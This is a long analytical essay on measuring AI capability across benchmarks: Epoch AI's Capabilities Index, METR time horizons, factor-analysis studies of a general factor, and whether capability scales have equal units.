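The score is a model's average over a whole benchmark. A standard item response model would use the passes and fails on individual questions, but many benchmarks do not publish them.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The joint fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

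They still had to choose a zero and a unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60, OpenAI o1's is 2.28 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These choices don't establish whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

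To see how scores turn into capabilities, take two AI models that score 80% and 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 2. The inverse of the link function is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.386 for 80% and 0 for 50%. The difference in capability is

(1.386 − 0) / 2 = 0.69

Both models were scored on the same benchmark, so its difficulty cancels out. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year, so 0.69 units is about 15 months of progress.

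Scores of 95% and 65% are also 30 points apart, but by the same formula they imply a difference of 1.16 units, or just over two years. Errors also matter more near the top, since raising a score from 50% to 52% adds 0.04 units, while raising one from 95% to 97% adds 0.27. The benchmarks on which a model gets a middling score therefore give the joint fit the most information about that model.

Some of the researchers' choices are hard to defend in principle. Every benchmark has the same weight, whether it contains fifty questions or sixteen thousand, so splitting one in half would double its weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because nearly all the models tested on them scored close to zero. But the choice of benchmarks seems to matter little for the overall trend. The researchers refitted the scale 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The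 median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

### Predicting scores on tests that a model has not taken

A strong general factor should let a forecaster predict how an AI model will do on a test it hasn't taken. Checking such predictions is a stricter test of the factor than measuring the share of variance it explains, because a prediction can turn out wrong.

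*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports such a check. The researchers divided their scores into ten parts and predicted each part from a scale fitted to the other nine. The predictions explained 86% of the variation, and a typical miss was about 10 percentage points. One capability estimate per model is therefore enough to tell a score of 30% from one of 70%, but not to rank two models whose expected scores are 5 points apart.

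Some of the successes in the 86% are easy, because a forecaster who knows that a benchmark is easy can predict high scores on it without knowing much about the models. That knowledge doesn't help explain why models score differently on the same benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation for those with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures include the scores used in the fit. Some of the remaining errors are systematic, since some developers' models consistently do better or worse than predicted on particular kinds of test.

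A common scale also lets forecasters look for changes of pace in one long series. The researchers found that progress on this scale sped up in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Every simulated AI model had only one ability, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in reality.

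### Predicting time horizons from other benchmarks

METR's time horizon is a useful test of the general factor because METR measures it with its own tasks, at considerable expense. The researchers behind the ECI method compared their capabilities with the horizons that Kwa and colleagues had published. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the AI models and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

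The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, were less accurate than giving every model the same average horizon, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. A few benchmarks beat the combined scale, but only on about half as many models or fewer.

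| AI model | Capability | Predicted horizon | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |

These predictions are good, but the models were released over a period when everything was improving, so even a rough measure of progress would correlate highly with METR's horizons. Comparing models released at the same time is more informative.

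Such a comparison became possible in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day. Before METR had published results for either, one forecaster tried to predict their 50% horizons from other benchmarks. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data and estimated models' abilities from ten benchmarks of programming or difficult reasoning, then fitted a straight line to eight models from 2025 to predict the logarithm of METR's horizon from ability.

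Only three scores were available for Codex and four for Opus 4.6. The models shared only one benchmark, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The forecaster's Twitter followers expected, on average, 8.7 hours for Codex and 7.9 hours for Opus. The calculation put Codex close to their estimate and Opus far above it, mainly because of one excellent Opus result on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published favorable scores, and guessed lower figures that were closer together.

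| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' average guess | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Forecaster's adjusted guess | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours |
| METR's first published estimate | 14.5 hours | 6.5 hours |

The measured values are METR's figures of 20 February, which akimakimov (2026) recorded in *AGI Progress Journal*. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026), so the forecast was well within measurement error. METR's correction in March lowered the Opus estimate to about 12 hours, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. That is 38% above the forecast, a smaller difference than the 55% rise in GPT-5's horizon when METR changed its tasks.

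But a forecaster could have come equally close without benchmarks. GPT-5.2, released about two months earlier, had a horizon of 6.6 hours. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, two months of growth would bring that to about 9 hours. A trend gives the same forecast for two models released on the same day, so the benchmarks should have helped most with the difference between Opus and Codex. METR's first estimate for Opus was 2.2 times the one for Codex, but the adjusted guesses differed by only 5%.

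The unadjusted calculation had at least put Opus ahead. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results, which made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and another benchmark look harder. When the forecaster repeated the calculation, Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus. An estimate based on three or four scores is too fragile if a third model's results can reverse the order.

The gap between Opus and Codex looks larger in hours than in capability. On the scale the ECI researchers used, a factor of 2.2 in time horizon is only about 0.22 units, or less than five months of progress. The top ten models in their data lay within about 0.2 units of each other. A general factor can place a model in roughly the right period of progress, but ranking models this close requires more scores than were available here, or tests closer to METR's tasks.

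### General intelligence or general achievement

People who accept the general factor do not agree on what it is. In 2023, Ilić called it general intelligence and recommended it as the main measure of progress in language models, partly because a developer who reports it can't just pick the tests on which a new model does well. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it captures a broad underlying capability, but warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own area.

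By 2024, Ilić and Gignac had become more cautious. They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or "merely artificial general achievement". An achievement test measures what pupils have learned, while an intelligence test is supposed to use problems that are new to them. Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know which problems are new to them.

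Ilić and Gignac cite a 2011 proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, made after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He suggested giving computers specially written IQ tests at two levels. At the first, programmers could add data and methods to suit the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information by itself, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the second standard, because developers are not supposed to train them on benchmark questions. But they also note that these models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations.

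The difference matters most when a forecast goes beyond the kinds of tests in the data. If the factor is achievement, a rising ECI means that developers are preparing their models for more of what benchmarks contain. Forecasters could then easily predict scores on new tests of a familiar kind, but not performance on unfamiliar work.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks that AI companies advertise with those they ignore, using only benchmarks created since 2024. Capabilities estimated from the advertised ones were only 0.12 units higher on average, or about two and a half months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that companies merely train for the tests they report. It doesn't rule out general achievement, because the ignored benchmarks may test much the same skills.

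Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model completes a pattern of shapes or symbols. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking twice in the same place. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten AI models, the average result on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on eleven ordinary benchmarks.

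With only ten models, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. Even a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the general factor extends to tests very different from exam questions and programming tasks. But the picture version of the pattern test, taken alone, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average on ordinary benchmarks, although its results correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 results for the six models that had both.

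A general factor could also arise without any single mental faculty behind it. If developers mostly improve their models by giving them more of everything, scores on very different tests will rise together even if the skills behind them have little in common. Larger models do tend to score better on most tests, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, the ECI researchers estimated that ten times as much training computation added about 0.39 units of capability (0.28 to 0.46, depending on the generation), or eight months of progress at the usual rate.

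This explanation makes the factor more useful to forecasters in one respect, because spending and computing power are easier to project than an unexplained ability. It also means the correlations depend on how developers use those resources. A company that put most of its extra computation into one kind of task could raise scores on those tasks more than on others.

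## The case that the common factor is not one ability

Benchmark scores can correlate without any shared ability behind them. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Benchmark tables that cover several years have the same problem, since later AI models are better at almost everything.

### Correlation from a shared trend

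Take two skills that have nothing to do with each other, such as translating Latin and writing database queries, and suppose that developers improve both a little with every release. Each score has a variance of 1. Release date accounts for 80% of it and something specific to the skill for the other 20%:

score = √0.8 · date + √0.2 · specific part

The specific parts are unrelated, so the two scores correlate at √0.8 · √0.8, or 0.8. In a table of twelve such skills, the first principal component would account for 0.8 + 0.2/12, or 82%, of the variance. Studies of AI models have put the general factor's share at 66 to 85%, so skills improving over the same period could in principle produce an equally strong factor.

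To check for this, a researcher can subtract from each score the value that the model's release date predicts, and then correlate what is left. If date explains the same share R² of both scores, the remaining correlation is

(r − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the example, r and R² are both 0.8 and nothing remains.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made this correction for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. The shared trend had inflated the general factor, but most of it remained after the correction. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from about 0.88, the value implied by a 90% share across five tests, to 0.71, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively.

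*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a larger study, gives a less certain answer. It used the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as it stood on 6 July 2026, when 96 entries had scores on all twelve of the chosen benchmarks. Each entry is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explained. Correcting for release date lowered this share to 59.6%.

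The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so date might make no difference or might account for almost half of the first factor's share. With one entry per model, the drop was 24 points. But date explained only about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor, and it would explain nearly all of it if the benchmarks had nothing else in common.

These corrections may not remove all of the trend. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. If progress sped up in 2024, the newest models would score above the line on every benchmark, so the corrected scores would still be correlated. Developers also release small, cheap models alongside large ones. The small ones do worse on most tests, and release date cannot explain that difference.

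*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, controls for model size. It covers 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 multiple-choice tasks, mostly tests of reasoning. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's number of parameters. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

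The thesis's own results do not support this. Model size explained only 47% of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance common to the tasks. When Kearns included size and also rescaled the scores with the inverse of a logistic curve, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Rescaling without including size gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling caused the split. All three new factors also rise with model size and probably correlate with each other, which leaves room for a general factor above them.

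It is also unclear how much of the trend with release date a forecaster should remove from the scores. Zhu points out that this trend includes real progress from newer data, algorithms and training. Anyone extending a capability curve wants to keep it, because it is what they are extending. The trend is a bigger problem for predictions about tasks that nobody has measured. Scores on Latin and database queries would keep rising together for as long as developers worked on both, but that wouldn't help a forecaster predict a third skill that developers ignored.

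### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

A general factor can also coexist with narrower ones, and different methods describe the same table in different ways. Suppose a table has two mathematics tests and two language tests. Tests in the same subject correlate at 0.8 and tests in different subjects at 0.6. An analyst could report any of the following:

- One factor, because the first component has 75% of the variance and the second only 15%.
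- Two factors, one for each subject, that correlate with each other at 0.75.
- Three factors, namely a general one with a loading of 0.77 on every test, one for mathematics and one for language, each with a loading of 0.45 on its own two tests.

The two-factor and three-factor descriptions both reproduce every correlation in the table exactly, so finding several factors does not by itself contradict a general factor. How strongly the factors correlate matters more.

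Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. Any general factor above these three would be much weaker than the one in the example.

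The evidence is thin, however. The three factors fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, and the reasoning factor depends on two versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. These two versions scored 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.0. Together they account for about four fifths of the variance in reasoning scores.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, provides more convincing evidence of separate abilities. Models with this training tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If training caused both differences, a single ability cannot explain them. But few current benchmarks test next-word prediction, so this split may hardly affect capability curves.

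In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and settled on eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with more variance than a single test. This rule is lenient and would keep more than a dozen factors from a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns. They also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance in total. Finally, they assumed that the factors do not correlate, which means a general ability can only appear spread across several of them.

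The eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models, so they are not just noise. But Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Thirteen of the models also had human ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The average of a model's eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these ratings, compared with 0.86 for the plain average of its task scores. Thirteen models are too few to establish that the plain average is better, but the result gives no reason to prefer the factors for an overall ranking.

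Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. On answers held out of the fit, this structure gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of success than an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general factor. Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, but they fitted the correlations between questions much worse.

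One number per model explained most of the variation in scores, and the benchmark factors added a little. Such a factor need not be an ability, because it could come from the format of the questions. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models, as in Ilić's 2023 study.

| Study | AI models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
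|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3, correlated |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8, assumed uncorrelated |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5, one of them dominant before rescaling |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | 1 general and 6 specific |
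| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The number of factors a study finds depends on its choice of tests as well as its method. The studies that found the most factors used many narrow tasks, while those that found a single factor used a few popular benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues regard their single factor partly as a limitation of current evaluation, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

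Parallel analysis can also be too strict when one factor is very strong, because it compares the remaining components with those of random tables, where no component accounts for most of the variance. The twelve benchmarks in Zhu's table have a total variance of 12. The first component accounts for 9.53 of it, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven, an average of 0.22 each. The second component has 0.91, about four times that average, but parallel analysis rejects it because the second component of a random table can reach 1.57.

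Zhu therefore also tested whether extra factors improve predictions, even if they fail the rule. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors also improved predictions on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The advantage reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods instead of linear ones, although the decision-tree methods predicted the professional benchmarks less well overall.

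Kearns ran a similar comparison, in which predictions on hidden tasks had an average squared error of 1.16 with several factors and 1.47 with principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The scores probably contain something beyond the general factor, but it makes predictions on familiar kinds of test only a few percentage points more accurate.

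### Whether the factor has weakened since 2024

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined. In his account, all developers took the same approach until then, training larger models on more data, and afterwards began to specialise. The first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He grouped the models he studied by period and calculated the first component for each period, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

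| Period | AI models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Four models are too few to support the figure in the last row. They can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance. With four tests that have nothing in common, it would typically account for about 60%. For any pair of tests, a correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% interval from −0.90 to 0.98. Krakauer treats the figure as descriptive because four models are too few for parallel analysis. In the periods he could test, no second component passed that analysis.

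The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second, and it may not reflect specialisation. The first period lasted thirteen months and the second only six, so the shared trend had about twice as long to raise the correlations. Krakauer dismisses this explanation, arguing that there is hardly any trend within six months. That fairly describes the second period but not the first, since he estimates that scores on the competition-mathematics benchmark rose by 34 percentage points a year.

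The models may also have become more alike. Suppose a single ability accounts for 90% of the variance in every score and random error for 10%. If the differences in ability between models halve while the error stays the same, the variance due to ability falls by three quarters. The ratio of ability variance to error variance falls from 9 to 2.25, and the correlation between tests falls from 0.90 to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. With four tests, the first component's share of the variance falls from about 92% to 77%, even though the tests still measure one ability. Saturated benchmarks also lower the first component's share in this way.

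Other calculations show no such decline. When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component on the same four benchmarks never explained less than 90% of the variance. Zhu's July 2026 table contains far more recent models and includes harder benchmarks, and its first component explains 79%.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that, after he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He takes this to mean that improving one capability comes at the expense of another. But removing the component forces most of these correlations to be negative. Once a model's overall level is removed, its remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so a model that does better than expected on one test must do worse than expected on others. For five tests with similar weights, the average remaining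 correlation has to be about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24.

Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with short programming problems (0.53). These correlations suggest two narrower skills, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 19 models.

### One ability or many separate investments

The statistics so far describe how scores move together, but even a very strong general factor would not explain why. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post based on the data behind the ECI, the first component accounts for about half of the variance, and all of its weights are positive. That share is smaller than in most other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include tests of computer use, video and computer games.

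Parallel analysis gives borderline support for a second component. Models score high on it if they do well at tasks such as operating office software, and low if they do well at understanding video or at the hardest mathematics. It has been called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI. The pattern could be partly an artefact, because the analysis filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which are often from the same company. But it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming and other multi-step work, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

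Epoch AI's post describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things. This is like the example of Latin and database queries, with a commercial reason for the abilities to improve together. In a contingent world, abilities could be correlated even among models released on the same day, if some companies spend more than others on everything.

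AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in how much developers now invest in specialised training data and in practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to do so if training on one kind of task improved all the others, although the specialised training may also generalise well.

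There is a third possibility, which psychologists have known about since the early dispute over Spearman's general factor. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping skills can produce such a factor without any single cause. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and a test score is the number of skills the test-taker has out of those that the test requires. One test requires 81 of them and another 49, both chosen at random. On average they share about 40, and their scores correlate at

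40 / √(81 · 49) = 0.63

This correlation equals 0.9 times 0.7, the square roots of the proportions of skills that the two tests require. Spearman took the same product rule as the mark of a common factor, with 0.9 and 0.7 as the loadings. Thomson's tests and Spearman's would therefore produce the same pattern of correlations, and no analysis of the table could tell them apart. The general factor would be real as a summary of how many skills someone has, but it would not cause anything. Krakauer makes the same distinction between a regularity in test scores and an ability that explains them.

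In Thomson's account, improving a skill that several tests share would raise scores on all of them. Better arithmetic, for example, would raise scores in physics, accounting and engineering, and a developer would have to improve it only once. In a purely contingent world, gains in one subject would not carry over to the others.

These differences matter when a forecaster extends a trend to a task that nobody has tested or trained for. Suppose that all the tests have equally steep logistic curves, that the best models now score 12% on the new task, and that general capability rises by enough to take a typical benchmark from 50% to 88%.

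| If the general factor comes from | Later score on the new task | What would slow the trend |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | 50% | A limit on raising that ability |
| Overlapping skills, with half of the gain carrying over | 27% | Fewer remaining skills that many tasks share |
| Separate investments | 12% | Less growth in spending on training |

The trend on existing benchmarks looks the same in all three rows. In its post, Epoch AI sees no reason in principle why developers could not train models on everything, so improvement could remain broad even in a contingent world. It would last only as long as growing investment paid for it, because developers would have to pay for each gain on each benchmark separately. A forecaster would then have to find out whether anyone has a reason to train models for the task in question and whether suitable data exist, neither of which can be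 learned by extrapolating the ECI.

Epoch AI proposes to tell the worlds apart by testing models on an unusual task that they have not seen in training. If scores follow the general factor, the result supports the deep world. The test should compare models of similar age and size, because otherwise the shared trend will produce a correlation by itself. About a dozen models might be enough to detect a strong relationship, since a correlation of 0.7 among twelve has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.91. Deciding what counts as unusual would be harder, because outsiders cannot see the training data. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, since those on which leading models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

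The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come closest to this experiment so far. The correlation was high for the average of the tests but almost zero for the picture puzzles, and the researchers did not correct for release date. Even a clear correlation would not rule out Thomson's account, because an unusual test may still draw on common skills.

AI developers could test this more directly by training one of two copies of the same model intensively on a narrow skill, then comparing both copies on a wide range of unrelated tests. If the common factor is a single ability, the trained copy would improve on nearly all of them. If it reflects separate skills that happen to improve together, the trained copy would improve only on the skill it had practised. If the skills overlap, the gains would shrink as the tests became less similar to the training, and forecasters could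 use the rate of decline to judge how far from existing benchmarks they could safely extend a trend.

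## Whether capability scales have equal units

Even if a single ability lies behind all the benchmarks, forecasting how fast it will grow requires a scale with equal units, meaning that each point stands for the same amount of progress. Progress looks steady on one of the two best-known scales and accelerating on the other. Over the same years, the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially.

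### One record in different units

The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include both measures and each model's average score on METR's older task suite.

| AI model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Average score on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes | 48% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes | 56% |
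| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 minutes | 65% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 minutes | 75% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the time horizon doubled 4.7 times. That is about 5 points per doubling, the rate Epoch AI gave when the index launched. So linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon are the same progress in different units. But this rate is only an average. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are level on the ECI, but Opus 4.5 has twice the horizon. Gemini 2.5 Pro (the June 2025 version) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both score 146, but their horizons are 39 and 122 minutes, respectively.

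The average score fits the same pattern. Between a version of GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5, it rose by 54 percentage points while the horizon doubled 8.9 times, or about 6 points per doubling. *General capability*, an EA Forum essay (Lewis, 2026), gives the same rate for METR's results.

This rate follows from the distribution of METR's task lengths, which range from about 3 seconds to 30 hours, or 15 doublings. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, each doubling would contain a fifteenth of the tasks, or 6.7%. When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve moves one doubling to the right, so the model gains about that share of the tasks. Among the earliest models the rate was only about 3 points per doubling, which suggests that METR's suite has fewer tasks per doubling at the short end.

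The exponential growth in METR's chart can also be described as a steady rise in the share of tasks solved. Both descriptions are accurate, but the data do not show which one, if either, is proportional to capability.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Type of scale | Permitted changes | Example | Claims it supports |
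|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race | A is better than B |
| Interval | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one | Degrees Celsius | This gain is larger than that one |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length in metres | A is twice as long as B |

The claim that "progress is speeding up" compares the sizes of two gains, so it requires an interval scale. The claim that "capability is growing exponentially" requires a ratio scale, because growth by a constant factor only makes sense when zero means no capability. The ECI has an arbitrary zero, so a score of 150 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 75, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

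A benchmark score is on a ratio scale, since 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%. But those ratios may not carry over when the score is used as a proxy for something else. Lewis compares this to football. Sprint times measure running speed very well, and faster players tend to be better, but nobody thinks a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises a similar problem with benchmarks that mix many tasks. If the designers included sixty similar problems, learning one new skill could let a model solve all sixty at once, making its score jump. Combining many benchmarks might average out such distortions, but Vaintrob is sceptical because benchmarks are not independent. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

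### How the link function sets the ECI's intervals

The ECI is meant to be an interval scale. Lewis argues that its intervals come mainly from the choice of link function, the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score.

Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the ECI's logistic curve, the gain from 50% to 70% is 0.85 units of capability, and the gain from 70% to 90% is 1.35 units, or 59% larger. If the link function were instead a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the same scores would give two equal gains.

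The data hardly favour either the logistic curve or the clipped straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the two, and according to a footnote in *General capability*, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line 86.8%. Chess had better data for a similar choice, and the Elo rating system switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted. On AI benchmarks, results near the extremes are too noisy to settle the choice.

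The choice of curve makes little difference to the chart's overall shape, as Lewis accepts. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all models barely changes the chart, because the two correlate at about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of capability, since a company could move up a hundred ranks by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one. Because such a poor scale gives nearly the same chart, the chart's overall shape is a weak test of whether ECI points are equal units.

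A little algebra shows how much freedom there is. The ECI's formula for the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is σ(α(C − D)). Now define X = e^C and Y = e^D. The formula becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

Both versions predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no amount of score data can show whether C or X is the true measure of capability. If C rises in a straight line, X grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is a measure like X, and its logarithm is a measure like C.

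The ECI also assumes that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis considers this assumption more important than the choice of curve. If AI progress were slowing while each new benchmark separated models more sharply than the last, scores could rise just as they would if AI were improving steadily on unchanging benchmarks. Fitting the benchmarks jointly can distinguish the two cases only under the assumption of a shared shape. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, one could stretch any part of the capability scale and reshape the curves to compensate.

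Mokken scaling, a statistical method from the social sciences, assumes only that more capable test-takers do at least as well as less capable ones on every item. It does not require the items' response curves to share a shape. It can therefore rank test-takers by capability but cannot measure how far apart they are.

Educational testing has long had this difficulty. To follow children across school years, researchers link tests of increasing difficulty into one scale, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence for which is right. These researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

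### What equal discriminations would add

Researchers could instead give the units a concrete meaning by building a set of benchmarks that all have the same slope. With a slope of 1, a gain of 0.69 units doubles the odds of success on every benchmark in the set. A model that scored 20% would rise to 33%, one that scored 50% to 67%, and one that scored 80% to 89%. If some benchmarks had a slope of 2, the same gain would quadruple the odds on those, so a unit of capability would no longer have the same effect on the odds across the set.

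Elo ratings in chess have equal units in the sense that a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, whether they are both beginners or both grandmasters.

Such a scale would reliably measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but not how good a model is at mathematics or programming. If one pupil gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25, but few teachers would conclude that the first pupil is 2.25 times better at mathematics.

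Odds also depend on how small a difference the test can detect. In an example from a footnote in *General capability*, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will often hire Bob. Alice's odds are very different with the two employers, even though the productivity gap is the same.

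The psychologist Joel Michell argues that if every question had a perfectly sharp threshold, so that all test-takers above it passed and all below it failed, the results would rank the test-takers but not show how far apart they were. Sharper questions would thus destroy the interval scale, which raises doubt about whether it was ever real. Lewis is not sure the argument succeeds, because a question with a gradual curve can carry more information than one with a sharp threshold. But that is true only if the randomness in the answers comes from ability rather than from errors in the test.

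### If capability were proportional to time horizon

Time horizons at least have a true zero and a familiar unit. Lewis tests them by supposing that capability is proportional to the horizon. METR's newer suite gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain between two versions of the same product would then be more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

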